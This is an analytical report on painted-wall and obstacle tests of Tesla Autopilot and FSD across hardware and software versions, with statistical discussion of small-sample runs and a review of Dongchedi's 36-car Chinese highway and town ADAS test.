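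Hawkins is right that nobody could know in advance how FSD would behave, but a camera system also depends on its software, which may or may not use the fact that the wall grows larger in the image as the car approaches. The wall run therefore shows that Autopilot failed to respond to what the car's cameras recorded, but it can't show that no software could have stopped the car using the same images. Rober went further than his evidence when he said that "Tesla's optical camera system would absolutely smash through a fake wall".

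Electrek defended the choice to test Autopilot instead of FSD on different grounds, arguing that many more Teslas have Autopilot. This is a good reason if the aim is to learn how cars already on the road behave. Even then, the failure was unsurprising, given Tesla's own warning about Autosteer.

Hawkins also objected to the video's title, saying that neither vehicle was self-driving because Autopilot only assists a driver. Electrek answered that people have long casually called Autopilot self-driving, that Tesla uses the word for FSD, which isn't self-driving either, and that some more highly automated cars do use Luminar's lidar. It also noted that Rober names Autopilot in the first line of the video. Tesla North complained that he doesn't explain how Autopilot differs from FSD until nine minutes in. A viewer who stopped early could easily have missed the distinction.

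Some reports wrongly said that the car was using FSD. The Express Tribune (2025) wrote that FSD had disengaged before the crash. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025), from a site that strongly favours Tesla, introduced the video as one of FSD hitting a wall. The video's title doesn't change what the car did, but it probably led many people to blame FSD, which Rober never tested.

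### Two speeds and more than one take

Rober switches Autopilot on at 39 mph in the YouTube video, but at 42 mph and closer to the wall in the raw footage, so the two clips must come from different approaches. According to Electrek, Rober confirmed that he had used different takes to keep the video compelling. Hawkins found this unremarkable for a YouTuber with an audience as large as Rober's.

Combining footage from several takes is common in film-making, but it weakens the video as a test. An editor can join the start of one approach to the end of another, and the reports don't describe how the 39 mph approach ended. The car may have hit the wall or stopped on its own, or Rober may have braked. Because a crash leaves a large hole in the foam, any earlier takes must have ended in front of the wall, unless the crew repaired or replaced it.

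The number of takes matters because a film-maker is likely to show the most dramatic one. If a car failed to stop for the wall in 30% of approaches, for example, a crew that made up to five runs would have an 83% chance of filming a crash (1 − 0.7⁵). These figures are hypothetical, and nothing in the reports indicates that Rober's car ever stopped for the wall. But a crash on film shows only that the car can fail, and viewers can't estimate how often it does without the full list of runs.

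The timing does not support critics' argument that Rober switched Autopilot on too late. Tesla Oracle claimed that either generation of Tesla's computer would have failed if a driver accelerated to about 40 mph and engaged Autopilot at the last moment. But Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla commentator, measured 3.8 seconds between activation and impact. At 42 mph (18.8 m/s), the car was then about 71 metres from the wall. It needed about 31 metres to stop, assuming the system took half a second to respond and then braked hard, at 8 metres per second squared. That left 40 metres, or about two seconds, to detect the wall. AEB was also available throughout the approach.

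Merritt's complaint about fairness has more merit. He asked whether the Lexus's system had been on for much longer before its run. A week after the video came out, Tesla Oracle noted that Rober had not answered.

Hawkins also thought the crew had probably cut partway through the wall beforehand, because the hole had such a neat cartoon outline. This suggests that they expected a crash, but it would not have made the wall harder to detect, and a visible cut would have given the cameras an extra edge to detect. He thought that someone had also digitally altered a phone in some interior shots. The phone is irrelevant to the braking, but as Hawkins said, an undisclosed edit gives viewers a reason to wonder what else the makers changed.

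### The last 17 frames

When Rober posted the raw footage, he wrote that he was "not sure why it disengages 17 frames before hitting the wall" and that his feet weren't touching the pedals. According to Tangermann's *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*, the YouTuber Kevin Paffrath argued that Rober had switched Autopilot off himself. Others accused Tesla of programming Autopilot to switch off so that the company could avoid blame.

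Rober did not give the clip's frame rate, but 30 frames per second is common and a reasonable assumption. At that rate, 17 frames last 0.57 seconds, and a car at 42 mph covers 10.6 metres in that time. A hard stop from this speed takes about 22 metres even if the brakes respond instantly. The table shows that the conclusion depends little on the assumed frame rate. The calculation also assumes that the clip runs at normal speed and that the car stayed at 42 mph.

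| Assumed frames per second | Time left | Distance left | Impact speed with immediate full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.71 s | 13.3 m | 26 mph |
| 30 | 0.57 s | 10.6 m | 30 mph |
| 60 | 0.28 s | 5.3 m | 37 mph |

By the time Autopilot switched off, it had already failed to react in time to avoid the wall, regardless of who or what switched it off. If the system needed half a second to respond, it had to start reacting 31 metres from the wall, about 50 frames before impact at 30 frames per second. Autopilot was still on at that point and stayed on for roughly another 33 frames without braking.

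It is still unclear why Autopilot switched off. In his statement, Rober said what his feet were doing but not his hands, and Hawkins mentions the theory that Rober's grip on the steering wheel disengaged the system. Autopilot may also have switched itself off, as the US regulator found it had done less than a second before impact in earlier crashes. Electrek took this as a sign that the software had detected the collision too late and given up control instead of braking. That would fit the timing, since the painted scene looks least like a real road in the last few metres, but the video isn't enough to confirm it.

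The accusation about blame is weaker. Hawkins noted that the regulator had found no evidence of bad intent, and that Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if it happens within five seconds of the system switching off. Under that rule, a crash 0.57 seconds after the system switched off would still count.

### Luminar's part in the video

Luminar lent Rober the Lexus. He wrote in the video's description that "no compensation was given, and this is not a paid promotion." Luminar declined to comment, according to *Luminar Stock Jumps as Viral Video Backs Its Tech Over Tesla*, a Bloomberg report published by Transport Topics.

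The critics didn't believe Rober. Tesla North pointed to the Luminar shirts and stickers in the video and to a link on the company's website, which Luminar later removed, according to Hawkins. Luminar also promoted the video on X and LinkedIn the day it came out. Paffrath alleged that the company had paid Rober, and Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137*, a motoring newsletter, mentions speculation that he owned Luminar shares or had bet against Tesla's. Neither report offers evidence for these claims. Agent009, in *Tesla Fan Recreates Infamous Painted Wall Crash Test With Opposite Results*, says that Luminar's chief executive was an old acquaintance of Rober's who had donated to one of his campaigns. If so, Rober should have told viewers, though a donation to a campaign is not payment for a video.

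Luminar's shares rose 27% on 17 March, the first day of trading after the video, and 65% over the week, from $5.05 to $8.35. Electrek attributed the rise to publicity, because the video introduced a small company to the many people who follow Tesla's shares. The rise shows how much a supplier can gain from such a test, but it is not evidence of a deal.

Luminar's involvement created a conflict of interest even if no payment was involved, because the company provided the Lexus and had a strong commercial interest in how it performed. This does little to undermine the Tesla's result, since the Model Y was Rober's own car and Luminar had no control over its software. It matters much more for the Lexus, which Luminar could have prepared for these particular obstacles. A production car from a dealer would have been a better comparison, although few cars on sale had lidar.

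The choice of tests also favoured lidar. Fog, heavy rain, glare and a printed picture are all hard for cameras. None of the six tests used a mirror or a very dark surface, or required the car to read a sign or a traffic light, all of which would have been harder for lidar. Rober may have chosen the tests because they were entertaining to watch, but the choice affected the score whatever his reason.

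### What the wall run establishes

The raw footage is good evidence that one Model Y, with Autopilot on, failed to brake for one foam wall at about 42 mph. AEB also failed to brake. The footage is enough to refute the claim that these two systems always stop for a large object in the lane.

Rober gave neither the software version nor the car's model year, as Tesla Oracle pointed out. The model year would have indicated the generation of the car's computer. Agent009 describes the car as an older one with HW3, but doesn't say how this was established. Without these details, another tester can't repeat the run on the same system. If a different Tesla later stops for a similar wall, the reason could be newer software, a newer computer, better cameras or a less convincing picture.

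Even less is public about the Lexus. It was a prototype, and Agent009 says that a Luminar engineer came with it. PetaPixel published a picture, apparently from inside the lidar car, that shows the driver holding the steering wheel and a large monitor displaying sensor data. The reports don't explain what made the car brake. Luminar may have installed something close to a production AEB system or a simple rule to stop for any upright surface in the lane, or the driver may have braked after a warning. All of these would look much the same on video. The Lexus runs are consistent with the physical prediction that a lidar can detect the wall in time, but they don't show how a production car with lidar would respond.

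Tesla did not respond to Bloomberg or Popular Science. Rober had not replied to Hawkins when the article came out, though he later discussed the allegations in a YouTube interview. Jalopnik argued that Tesla would sue if the video were deceptive, and asked why it hadn't. The lack of a lawsuit is weak evidence either way, because suing is slow and would have drawn more attention to the crash.

Tesla had responded differently to an earlier video of a similar staged test. In August 2022 its lawyers demanded that the Dawn Project, a group campaigning against FSD, take the video down, according to Fortune (2022). That dispute was also about whether the software was on. Tesla's lawyers relied on Electrek's claim that FSD was "never engaged", because it needs map data and the test took place on a closed course. Some Tesla fans tried to disprove the result by repeating the test with real children,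 until YouTube's moderators intervened.

Rober's raw footage settled whether Autopilot was on, but it shows only one approach to the wall. A log of the software version, the active system and the driver's steering and pedal inputs would have answered most of the remaining factual questions about his Tesla. Uncut footage of every approach, including any in which the car stopped, would have answered the rest.

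## Repeat tests and the comparison of software versions

Critics of Rober's video said that FSD would have done better than Autopilot. About a week later, the YouTuber Kyle Paul drove an older and a newer Tesla at a printed wall with FSD on. The older car did not stop by itself and the newer one did. Carscoops, a car-news site, attributed the difference mainly to newer versions of FSD. That may be right, but the two cars also had different computers and cameras, so the test could not isolate the effect of the software. Most later tests have the same problem.

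### Kyle Paul's first wall

Paul set up his wall on a closed course and parked a U-Haul truck behind it. His first car was a 2022 Tesla Model Y with Hardware 3 (HW3) and Full Self-Driving (FSD) version 12.5.4.2. According to MotorBiscuit, the car approached the wall at about 40 mph and Paul braked to stop it. On the next run he let FSD drive for a while before the car reached the wall, which addresses the complaint that Rober had switched Autopilot on too late. Paul had to brake again.

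In *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall*, Tangermann quotes Paul as saying that he braked with full force. This suggests that the car was already near the minimum distance for a hard stop, roughly 20 metres at that speed. If so, it was too late for FSD to stop in time, even if it was about to react. The touchscreen did not show the wall until Paul had crept forward and the car was almost touching it. Carscoops reports Rober's suggestion that the parking sensors, not the driving software, detected the wall at that point.

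Paul then switched to a friend's 2025 Cybertruck, which had HW4 and FSD 13.2.8. He took his feet off the pedals, and the truck slowed and stopped in front of the wall. It stopped again when he repeated the run.

The exact number of runs is uncertain, but two with each vehicle is a safe minimum. MotorBiscuit describes two with each, while Dnistran (2025), in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*, says that Paul ran the Cybertruck "several times".

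The Cybertruck's speed is also unclear. The only distances come from Bill, a writer for TechEBlog, who says the wall appeared on the truck's screen 20 to 30 feet away and the truck stopped 5 to 10 feet short of it. That leaves at most 25 feet (7.6 metres) for the stop, which is enough from 25 mph but far too little from 40 mph. Either the truck approached more slowly than the Model Y, it began braking well before the screen showed the wall, or the distances are wrong.

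### Differences between the two vehicles

Any of these differences could have contributed to the result:

- The Model Y ran FSD 12.5.4.2 and the Cybertruck ran 13.2.8.
- The Model Y had the older computer.
- The Cybertruck's cameras record more detail.
- The Cybertruck is taller, so its forward cameras view the wall from higher up.
- Paul tested the Cybertruck later in the day.
- The two vehicles may have approached at different speeds.

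Tesla North's *Tesla’s FSD 13 Faces Mark Rober Wall Test* lists the general software updates as 2025.2.6 on the Model Y and 2024.45.32.20 on the Cybertruck. The Model Y had the newer update but the older driving software, so a test report that gives only the update number can mislead.

Camera height matters because a picture of a road lines up with the real road only from the height where the photo was taken. If a camera is 30 centimetres higher than that, the painted horizon appears about 0.6 degrees below the real one when the wall is 29 metres away. Paul's picture may have lined up better for one of the two vehicles, the Model Y or the Cybertruck, than for the other.

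Accounts conflict on how light it was during the Cybertruck runs. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) reports that daylight was fading, which made the wall stand out a little more. MotorBiscuit also says it was evening and adds that the printed colours were closer to daylight. Bill writes that the light was still bright. If the truck's headlights were on, they would have lit the wall much more strongly than a real road in the distance.

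The U-Haul stood behind the wall for both vehicles, so it cannot easily explain why one stopped and the other did not. But it makes Paul's wall harder to compare with Rober's, which was freestanding, because the cameras could have detected any part of the truck that showed around the edges as an ordinary obstacle. PetaPixel also found Paul's picture less convincing than Rober's.

### A second test with two Model Ys

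Paul removed some of these differences within days. Notebookcheck's *Model Y HW3 vs HW4 fake wall crash test*, published on 29 March 2025, describes a comparison between a 2022 Model Y with HW3 and a 2024 Model Y with HW4. *Man does his own Looney Tunes-style wall experiment with Tesla's autopilot* (Thompson, 2025) gives the software versions as 12.6.1 for the older car and "13.2.80" for the newer one, probably a mistake for 13.2.8.

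The HW3 car failed all three of its runs. Paul braked on the first two, and on the second the car did not register the wall until it was within a foot of it. On the third he did not brake, and the car drove through the wall. The HW4 car stopped every time, but neither account gives the number of runs.

The two Model Ys have much the same shape, so camera height is now unlikely to explain the difference. The HW3 car also had newer software than in the first test, where Dnistran had noted that version 12.5.4.2 was out of date. The third run removes any doubt about whether Paul had braked too early. Neither account describes the light, and Thompson says the HW4 car went first, which suggests that Paul tested one car after the other instead of alternating them. The two cars still differed in software, computer and cameras.

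### How HW3 and HW4 differ

HW4 has a more powerful computer and higher-resolution cameras. Singh, in *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video*, adds that FSD v13 can process the video at full resolution, and thinks this could have made the difference but isn't sure. The v13 release notes, copied in Not Tesla App's *Update 2025.14.9* (2025), list full-resolution video at 36 frames per second, a network designed for HW4, and training with 4.2 times as much data and five times as much computing power.

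According to Electrek's *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*, HW3 has 8 gigabytes of memory and about one-eighth of HW4's memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory. The computer must reread the network's parameters as new frames arrive, so low bandwidth limits how large a network it can run fast enough to keep up.

Higher resolution makes it easier to measure how the wall expands in the image as the car approaches. If a painted feature is 100 pixels wide and grows by two pixels per frame, a camera with twice as many pixels across the same view would record it as 200 pixels wide and growing by four. It could also pick up wrinkles and seams in the print that a coarser camera blurs. But a larger network or more training data could produce the same improvement in braking, and Paul's runs cannot separate these explanations.

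### What a few runs can establish

Suppose an HW3 car fails all three of its runs and an HW4 car passes all three. If the two cars were equally likely to fail, the three failures would be equally likely to fall on any three of the six runs, and there are 20 ways to choose those three. Only two of the 20 put all the failures on one car, so chance alone would produce such a split 10% of the time (*p* = 0.10 by the two-sided Fisher's exact test). With five runs per car there are 252 ways, and a complete split gives *p* = 0.008. Researchers often require a *p* below 0.05. Four runs per car meet this threshold only if the split is complete, while five still meet it if one run differs from the pattern.

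Fisher's test compares the two cars, but estimating the successful car's reliability requires a separate calculation. A car that fails a proportion *f* of its approaches will pass *n* in a row with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A car that fails 45% of the time will pass five in a row with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Five straight passes are therefore still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%.

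| Runs per car | *p* if one car always fails and the other never does | Highest failure rate still compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 26% |
| 59 | far below 0.00001 | 5% |

Across Paul's two tests, every HW3 run was a failure (at least five) and every HW4 run ended in a stop (at least four). A difference this large would be unlikely by chance alone (*p* = 0.008). Something about the HW4 runs made a stop more likely, but the *p*-value can't be used to identify what it was.

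The arithmetic also assumes that the runs are independent, and these were not. Software usually responds in nearly the same way to nearly identical images, so ten approaches to one wall on one afternoon are closer to a single experiment repeated ten times than to ten separate tests. Even 59 stops would put an upper bound on the failure rate only for that wall in that light.

More repeats do not remove a confound. Every Tesla might detect a certain wall in the evening and none might detect it at noon. A tester who ran one car at noon and another in the evening could then record 100 failures and 100 stops, with a tiny *p*-value, even though the cars are equally good. Every extra run would repeat the same difference in light. A few runs with both cars at noon would reveal the mistake, because both would fail.

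### v14 Lite and a comparison on the same hardware

In 2025, HW3 owners could not try the newer software because Tesla kept their cars on v12.6. Tesla began sending them FSD v14 Lite at the end of June 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 ‘Lite’ rollout to HW3 cars*. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said the build "distills the driving behavior from AI4's v14 series" into a form that suits HW3's cameras and computer.

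Distillation trains a smaller network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The smaller network can learn a response only if its own cameras record whatever that response depends on. If an HW4 car stops for a printed wall because the picture expands too fast, an HW3 car might learn to do the same, but not if the HW4 car is responding to fine texture that HW3's cameras can't resolve. Because v14 Lite is a different network from v14, test results for one do not carry over to the other.

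What v14 Lite does allow is a test of two generations of software on the same kind of computer and cameras. The YouTuber TechGeek Tesla came close to this in August 2026, in a test described by Stumpf, in *How Much Quicker Is The Newest Version Of Tesla FSD?*. He used a pulley to pull a human-looking dummy into the path of three Teslas travelling at 23 mph, and timed how long each took to react:

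| Hardware | FSD version | Reaction time | Distance covered before reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HW3 | 12.6.4 | 1.065 s | 11 m |
| HW3 | v14 Lite | 0.675 s | 7 m |
| HW4 | 14.3.4 | 0.450 s | 5 m |

The 0.39-second difference between the two HW3 cars is the nearest thing to a measurement of the effect of Tesla's software alone. At 23 mph, a car travels 4 metres in that time, and a hard stop takes only about 6.6 metres. However, the software versions were tested on two different cars, and Stumpf gives neither the number of runs nor how much the times varied between runs. If one car's times ranged over half a second, a gap of 0.39 seconds would be weak evidence of a software effect.

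The test also did not measure false alarms, which may become more common when a car reacts sooner. According to Electrek, some owners reported phantom braking after installing v14 Lite, and others said the extra processing made their cars' computers overheat. A car that reacts quickly to a human figure may also fail to respond to other objects. In the same month, an HW3 car running v14.1 Lite drove over a log without slowing.

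A painted wall would be a good test for both v14 Lite and the full v14, but there appears to be no documented run with either. One lead is a Chinese video posted on 6 August 2026, *一面伪装墙能骗过特斯拉纯视觉自动驾驶吗？* ("Can a disguised wall fool Tesla's vision-only self-driving?") by 小新正在场 (2026), but its caption gives neither the software version nor the result. There also appear to be no documented painted-wall runs with production cars from other makers, although someone may well have made one.

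### Dummies, chairs and falling objects

HW4 cars have stopped for a printed wall, but they do not stop for every obstacle. *Tesla owner puts FSD to the ultimate test by simulating pedestrians* (Fan, 2025) describes 14 tests that Paul ran in October 2025 on an HW4 Tesla, using signs, cones, pedestrians and a dummy. The car kept going past bright yellow "slow down" signs, even when Paul put one in the middle of the road or added a child-sized dummy. Its screen displayed the sign, but the car did not slow down. When a dummy crossed 75 to 85 feet ahead (about 23 to 26 metres), the car slowed or stopped in most runs. When the dummy crossed within 15 feet, the car could not stop in time, as expected at that distance.

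The YouTube channel Dirty Tesla has tested a wider range of obstacles. In November 2024 it tested a Cybertruck. *Tesla Cybertruck Driving On FSD Fails To Detect Mannequin* (Kothari, 2024) reports that the truck failed to detect several rolling and stationary objects and nearly drove over a mannequin. Two years later the channel tried objects that appear suddenly or fall from a trailer. *Tesla's FSD Is Put to the Ultimate Test* (Richman) describes those runs but does not give the FSD version or the number of attempts.

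In some of the 2026 runs, the test car followed another Tesla, which swerved at the last moment to reveal an obstacle. The leading car blocks the view, which makes this a hard case, and Tesla's manual warns of a similar one. The host reported that the car cleanly dodged a child mannequin on several runs and then a small chair. In a run set up for 50 mph, it braked hard and swerved around the chair, then backed up and made a U-turn that he couldn't explain. In an earlier chair run, with less room to steer, the car touched the chair, and the host said he had tried to brake but was too late.

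The car had more trouble with objects coming off the trailer. It almost hit a dog prop and responded little while the prop was still moving. It dodged slightly for a group of falling cones but hit one, and on another run it "just obliterated" them, in the host's words. It steered around the first tyre, though closer than he liked, and he took over from FSD on later tyre runs, including, by his account, the last one.

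Moving debris is difficult partly because its closing speed changes. An object that falls from a trailer at first travels almost as fast as the car behind it. Suppose it lands 30 metres ahead of a car doing a steady 40 mph and slides to a stop, losing 7 metres per second every second. Half a second later, the car is closing on it at only 3.5 metres per second, and dividing distance by closing speed gives a time to contact of 8.3 seconds. But the object keeps slowing down, so the car will reach it in about 2.5 seconds. Software that doesn't predict this deceleration will brake too late.

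The driver's use of the accelerator also complicates the results. In the 50 mph chair run and one of the cone runs, the host pressed the accelerator until shortly before the obstacle. FSD had not chosen the speed in those runs, and a Tesla slows down when the driver releases the pedal, even if the software has detected nothing. A recording of the pedals would show how much the software contributed to avoiding each obstacle.

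The table sets out the obstacle tests by version. "Driver braked" means that the tester prevented the crash.

| Test | Hardware | FSD version | Obstacle | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul, March 2025, first wall | HW3, Model Y | 12.5.4.2 | Printed wall, truck behind it | At least 2 | Driver braked every time |
| Same test | HW4, Cybertruck | 13.2.8 | Same wall, later in the day | At least 2 | Stopped every time |
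| Paul, March 2025, second test | HW3, Model Y | 12.6.1 | Printed wall | 3 | Driver braked twice, car drove through once |
| Same test | HW4, Model Y | 13.2.8 (probable) | Printed wall | Not stated | Stopped every time |
| Paul, October 2025 | HW4 | Not stated | Signs, cones, people, dummy | 14 | Mixed |
| TechGeek Tesla, August 2026 | HW3 | 12.6.4 | Dummy pulled into the road | Not stated | Reacted in 1.065 s |
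| Same test | HW3 | v14 Lite | Same | Not stated | Reacted in 0.675 s |
| Same test | HW4 | 14.3.4 | Same | Not stated | Reacted in 0.450 s |
| Dirty Tesla, November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Mannequin and chair behind a leading car | Not stated | Mostly avoided, one chair touched |
| Same test | Not stated | Not stated | Dog prop, cones and tyres from a trailer | Not stated | Cones hit, driver took over for some tyres |

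No two rows compare FSD versions in the same car.

### Automatic Collision Evasion

Since September 2026, testers have also had to consider Automatic Collision Evasion, which Tesla released with FSD v14.3.9. Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026) dates the update to 9 September. The function can switch FSD on while a human is driving. Unlike AEB, which can only brake, it can also steer around the obstacle, and it then keeps driving under FSD (Gear Live, 2026).

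Teslarati (2026) describes two situations that trigger the function. The first is an imminent frontal collision that braking alone may not prevent. This trigger works only on highways below 85 mph, on a surface that isn't slippery, and when the car detects no pedestrians or cyclists. The second is a driver who seems inattentive, such as one reaching into the back seat, or who seems to have switched FSD off by accident. The function runs only on HW4 cars with FSD and AEB both enabled. Once it takes over, the accelerator has no effect and light braking does not cancel the manoeuvre, so the driver has to turn the wheel firmly to regain control.

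As a result, someone who manually drives an HW4 car towards a wall to test AEB alone may end up testing FSD if the car classifies them as inattentive, perhaps because they are looking at the touchscreen. A tester who wants to test only AEB should therefore disable FSD beforehand and report having done so. The collision trigger is also hard to study on a closed course, because the software may not treat the track as a highway.

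The function does not solve the painted-wall problem, because the car must still detect that a collision is imminent. Even if it does, a wall across the whole road leaves it nowhere to steer.

### Long drives on public roads

Another way to compare versions is to count how often the driver has to intervene over a long distance. AMCI Testing, a US automotive research firm, tested two builds of FSD v12 (12.5.1 and 12.5.3) over more than 1,000 miles of city streets, rural highways, mountain roads and freeways. AMCI Testing (2024) reported over 75 interventions, or one every 13 miles. Under the firm's rule, set out in *Far from perfect results underscore a growing need for regulatory standards*, the driver takes control whenever FSD puts the occupants or anyone else at risk.

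AMCI Testing (2026) again drove more than 1,000 miles and found the system "dramatically improved", with strong lane positioning and control. The system still made several navigation errors that the firm called unacceptable. The announcement doesn't name the software version, and it doesn't give the number of interventions, so the rate can't be compared with the 2024 figure of one intervention per 13 miles. The 2026 drive also took place only in fair weather.

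Even with a figure for each software version, the comparison would depend on what each driver counts as a risk. Electrek compared AMCI's 2024 figure with data from owners, who had recorded more than 14,000 miles on v12.5.1 versions and reported 174 miles between critical disengagements. The owners' figure was 13 times AMCI's for similar software. Differences in the routes and in how cautious the drivers were probably explain most of the gap.

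Road driving is an especially poor test of how software handles unusual obstacles because drivers so rarely meet one. Suppose a car comes across something like a log or a chair in its lane once every 50,000 miles (an invented rate). A 1,000-mile drive would then have a 2% chance of including one, so the intervention count would almost certainly be the same whether the software braked for every such obstacle or ignored them all. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% would take 59 encounters without a failure. At this rate, collecting that many would take about 3 million miles.

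Tesla's fleet drives enough miles to meet many unusual obstacles, but the company's published crash rates do not separate out crashes involving them. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of FSD statistics, states that the fleet-wide studies do not control for weather, lighting, traffic density or how complex the situation was. A change in the crash rate between software versions could therefore come from drivers using FSD in easier places.

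### A test that would isolate the software

AMCI's 2024 car was a Model 3 with HW4, so FSD v12 ran on the newer hardware. A tester with such a car could have driven it at a wall using v12, then installed v13 and repeated the test. If the wall and the light stayed the same, any change in behaviour would have come from the software.

Doing this well is difficult because Tesla doesn't normally let owners go back to an earlier version. All the runs with the old software have to come first, and the weather, the light or the wall may change before the update arrives. Two cars of the same model and year, with the same hardware, get around this:

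1. Run both cars at the wall on the old version, to check that they behave alike.
2. Update one of them and leave the other as it is.
3. Run both again on the same day, drawing lots to decide which car goes next, so that changes in light affect both equally.
4. Mix in runs without the wall, also in random order, to count false alarms.
5. Add some runs at a blank wall of the same size. A car that stops for the blank wall but not for the printed one has been misled by the picture.

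Ten runs per car in each condition would be plenty to detect a difference as large as the one Paul found. The wall should be soft and have nothing behind it, so that the driver never has to brake and cut a run short. Both cars should have FSD on well before the wall and approach at the same speed, with nobody touching the pedals.

Testers should also record how far from the wall each car starts to brake, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. If one version starts braking at 60 metres and another at 23, both stop in time from 40 mph, but the second has only 3 metres to spare. Testers should use pictures of several roads, because a version that has learned to stop for one printed wall may still drive through another.

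## The 2025 Chinese test of 36 cars in staged hazards

Nearly all the tests described so far used one or two Teslas. In July 2025 the Chinese car-review platform Dongchedi, also called Dcar, published a much larger comparison. With driver assistance on, it drove 36 models from more than 20 brands at staged hazards on a closed highway, then tested 26 of them on closed town roads. The cars passed about a third of their runs, and a Tesla ranked first in both parts. Dongchedi is the car unit of TikTok's owner ByteDance and ran the test with the state broadcaster CCTV, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025).

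Drivers could plausibly meet most of these hazards, so the results are more relevant to ordinary driving than those from a painted wall. Testing cars from many makers also helps show whether a weakness is specific to one company's software or shared by most systems. However, the cars generally faced each hazard only once, and critics said they did not all approach at the same speed, so the results are better evidence about the group than about any one model.

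### The hazards

Dongchedi rented 15 kilometres of highway, according to Driving Enthusiast's *EPIC FAIL* (2025). Visor's *Someone conducted the mother of all self-driving tech tests* reports that the cars drove at about 120 km/h. According to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test*, a real highway was useful because some makers restrict their systems to public roads, so the full system may not run on a test track.

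The table describes four of the fifteen scenarios, three with an unusual obstacle on the highway and one with children in town:

| Hazard | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truck in roadworks | Highway at night; cones force a merge, and a truck on the shoulder sticks out into the open lane | 47% of cars avoided it |
| Crashed car | Highway at night; a car with its lights off stands across two lanes | Many cars hit it |
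| Boar | Highway; a dummy boar crosses the road | Only the Tesla Model X avoided it |
| Children | Town in daylight; four child dummies run out | 58% of cars stopped |

The other highway scenarios were a car ahead that changed lanes and revealed a stopped one, a lane closure with little warning, and a car that cut across from a slip road. The tasks in town included getting through a large roundabout, making a U-turn, and responding to a broken-down car, a reversing car, several scooters and a pedestrian on a crossing. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* describes these runs, which all took place at fairly low speeds and in good weather.

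Cars had to detect the highway hazards early. A car travelling at 120 km/h (33 m/s) needs 86 metres to stop if it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It needs about a third of that distance from 40 mph, the speed in the painted-wall tests.

The test with child dummies checked whether cars could anticipate a hazard as well as detect it. Two scooters stopped to let the dummies cross, which a careful driver would take as a warning, and the dummies then ran in front of the car. Some cars slowed down early, but eleven hit the dummies.

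### Pass rates

Luo's *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (2025), an article for the news site iChongqing, reports that Dongchedi put the average pass rate at 35.74%. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) lists 44 passes in 183 highway runs (24%) and 103 passes in 233 town runs (44%), for a combined pass rate of 35.3%. Dongchedi may have averaged the rates of the fifteen scenarios instead of pooling the runs, which could explain the small difference.

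The video's title advertised 216 crashes, which is the number of highway runs there would have been if all 36 cars had attempted all six scenarios. Only 183 runs took place, and the cars failed 139 of them. Some cars were too damaged to continue. A Mercedes C-Class, for example, lost its radar sensor when it hit the boar. In some of the harder scenarios, including the car cutting in from the slip road, Dongchedi entered only the best-performing model from each brand. The missing runs would probably have included many failures, so the highway pass rate for all 36 cars may be below the recorded 24%.

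Both Teslas, a Model 3 and a Model X, passed five of the six highway scenarios. The Model X avoided the boar but drove into a well-marked lane closure. The Model 3 handled the lane closure and detected the boar, but did not slow down enough to avoid hitting it. In town, the Model X passed eight of nine scenarios, failing only when it clipped the reversing car, and the Model 3 passed five.

Visor lists four other cars with three highway passes out of six: the Xpeng G6, Aito M9, Luxeed R7 and Denza Z9GT. iChongqing counts fifteen models that passed none. Small differences between these scores mean little, and the order of the cars below the Teslas could easily change in a second test. If all 36 cars were equally good, with a 24% chance of passing each of six runs, about four of them would score exactly three by luck. But the chance that two or more would score at least five is below 1%, so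 the Teslas' lead on the highway is hard to explain by luck.

A good highway score did not guarantee a good one in town. Keran (2025) reports in *Real-World ADAS Tests On Chinese Highways And Urban Roads* that Great Wall Motor's Wey Lanshan came third on the highway but was among the worst cars in town. Toyota's bZ3X did better in town, passing seven of nine tests there but only two of six on the highway.

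### How the cars failed

Many cars swerved before they braked, even when there were vehicles beside them, and then had to return to their lane and brake in the distance that remained. At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 metres during a one-second abandoned swerve, nearly half the braking distance of a hard stop. Electrek also reports that Dongchedi's driver often thought the cars were following too closely before the hazard appeared.

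Some cars did worse here than in Dongchedi's earlier tests of AEB. When the car ahead of a Xiaomi SU7 changed lanes and revealed the stopped car, the SU7 indicated that AEB was active and began to slow. It then briefly stopped slowing, braked again and crashed. The driving software and AEB may have interfered with each other, or the software may briefly have lost track of the obstacle. The footage fits both explanations, and there is no log from the car to help decide between them.

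In an interview with Dongchedi, Lu Guangquan, a professor at Beihang University in Beijing, argued that the systems haven't learned to handle rare hazards because their training data lacks examples of them. He said rule-based software would provide stronger safeguards because engineers can find and correct a faulty rule. Missing data could explain why nearly every car hit the boar, but it is a less convincing explanation for the failures in the town runs, because children and scooters are common in cities. When a scooter changed lanes in front of the cars, 62% of them failed. For the roundabout, Lu offered a different explanation, which was that if drivers in the training data often ignore the right of way, the software learns to ignore it too.

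### Cars with and without lidar

The Teslas had no lidar, while most of their competitors did, according to Keran. Lidar should have been most useful in the two night scenarios, because it supplies its own light, whereas a camera depends on headlights and other light in the scene. Even so, a Leapmotor C10 with lidar drove into the back of the truck.

The test can't show whether lidar helps, or by how much, because Tesla's cars differ from the others in their software, their training data and the company's years of experience, as well as in their sensors. If, hypothetically, lidar raised any car's pass rate by 10 percentage points and Tesla's software raised it by 50, Teslas without lidar would beat every rival that has it, even though adding lidar would improve the Teslas too.

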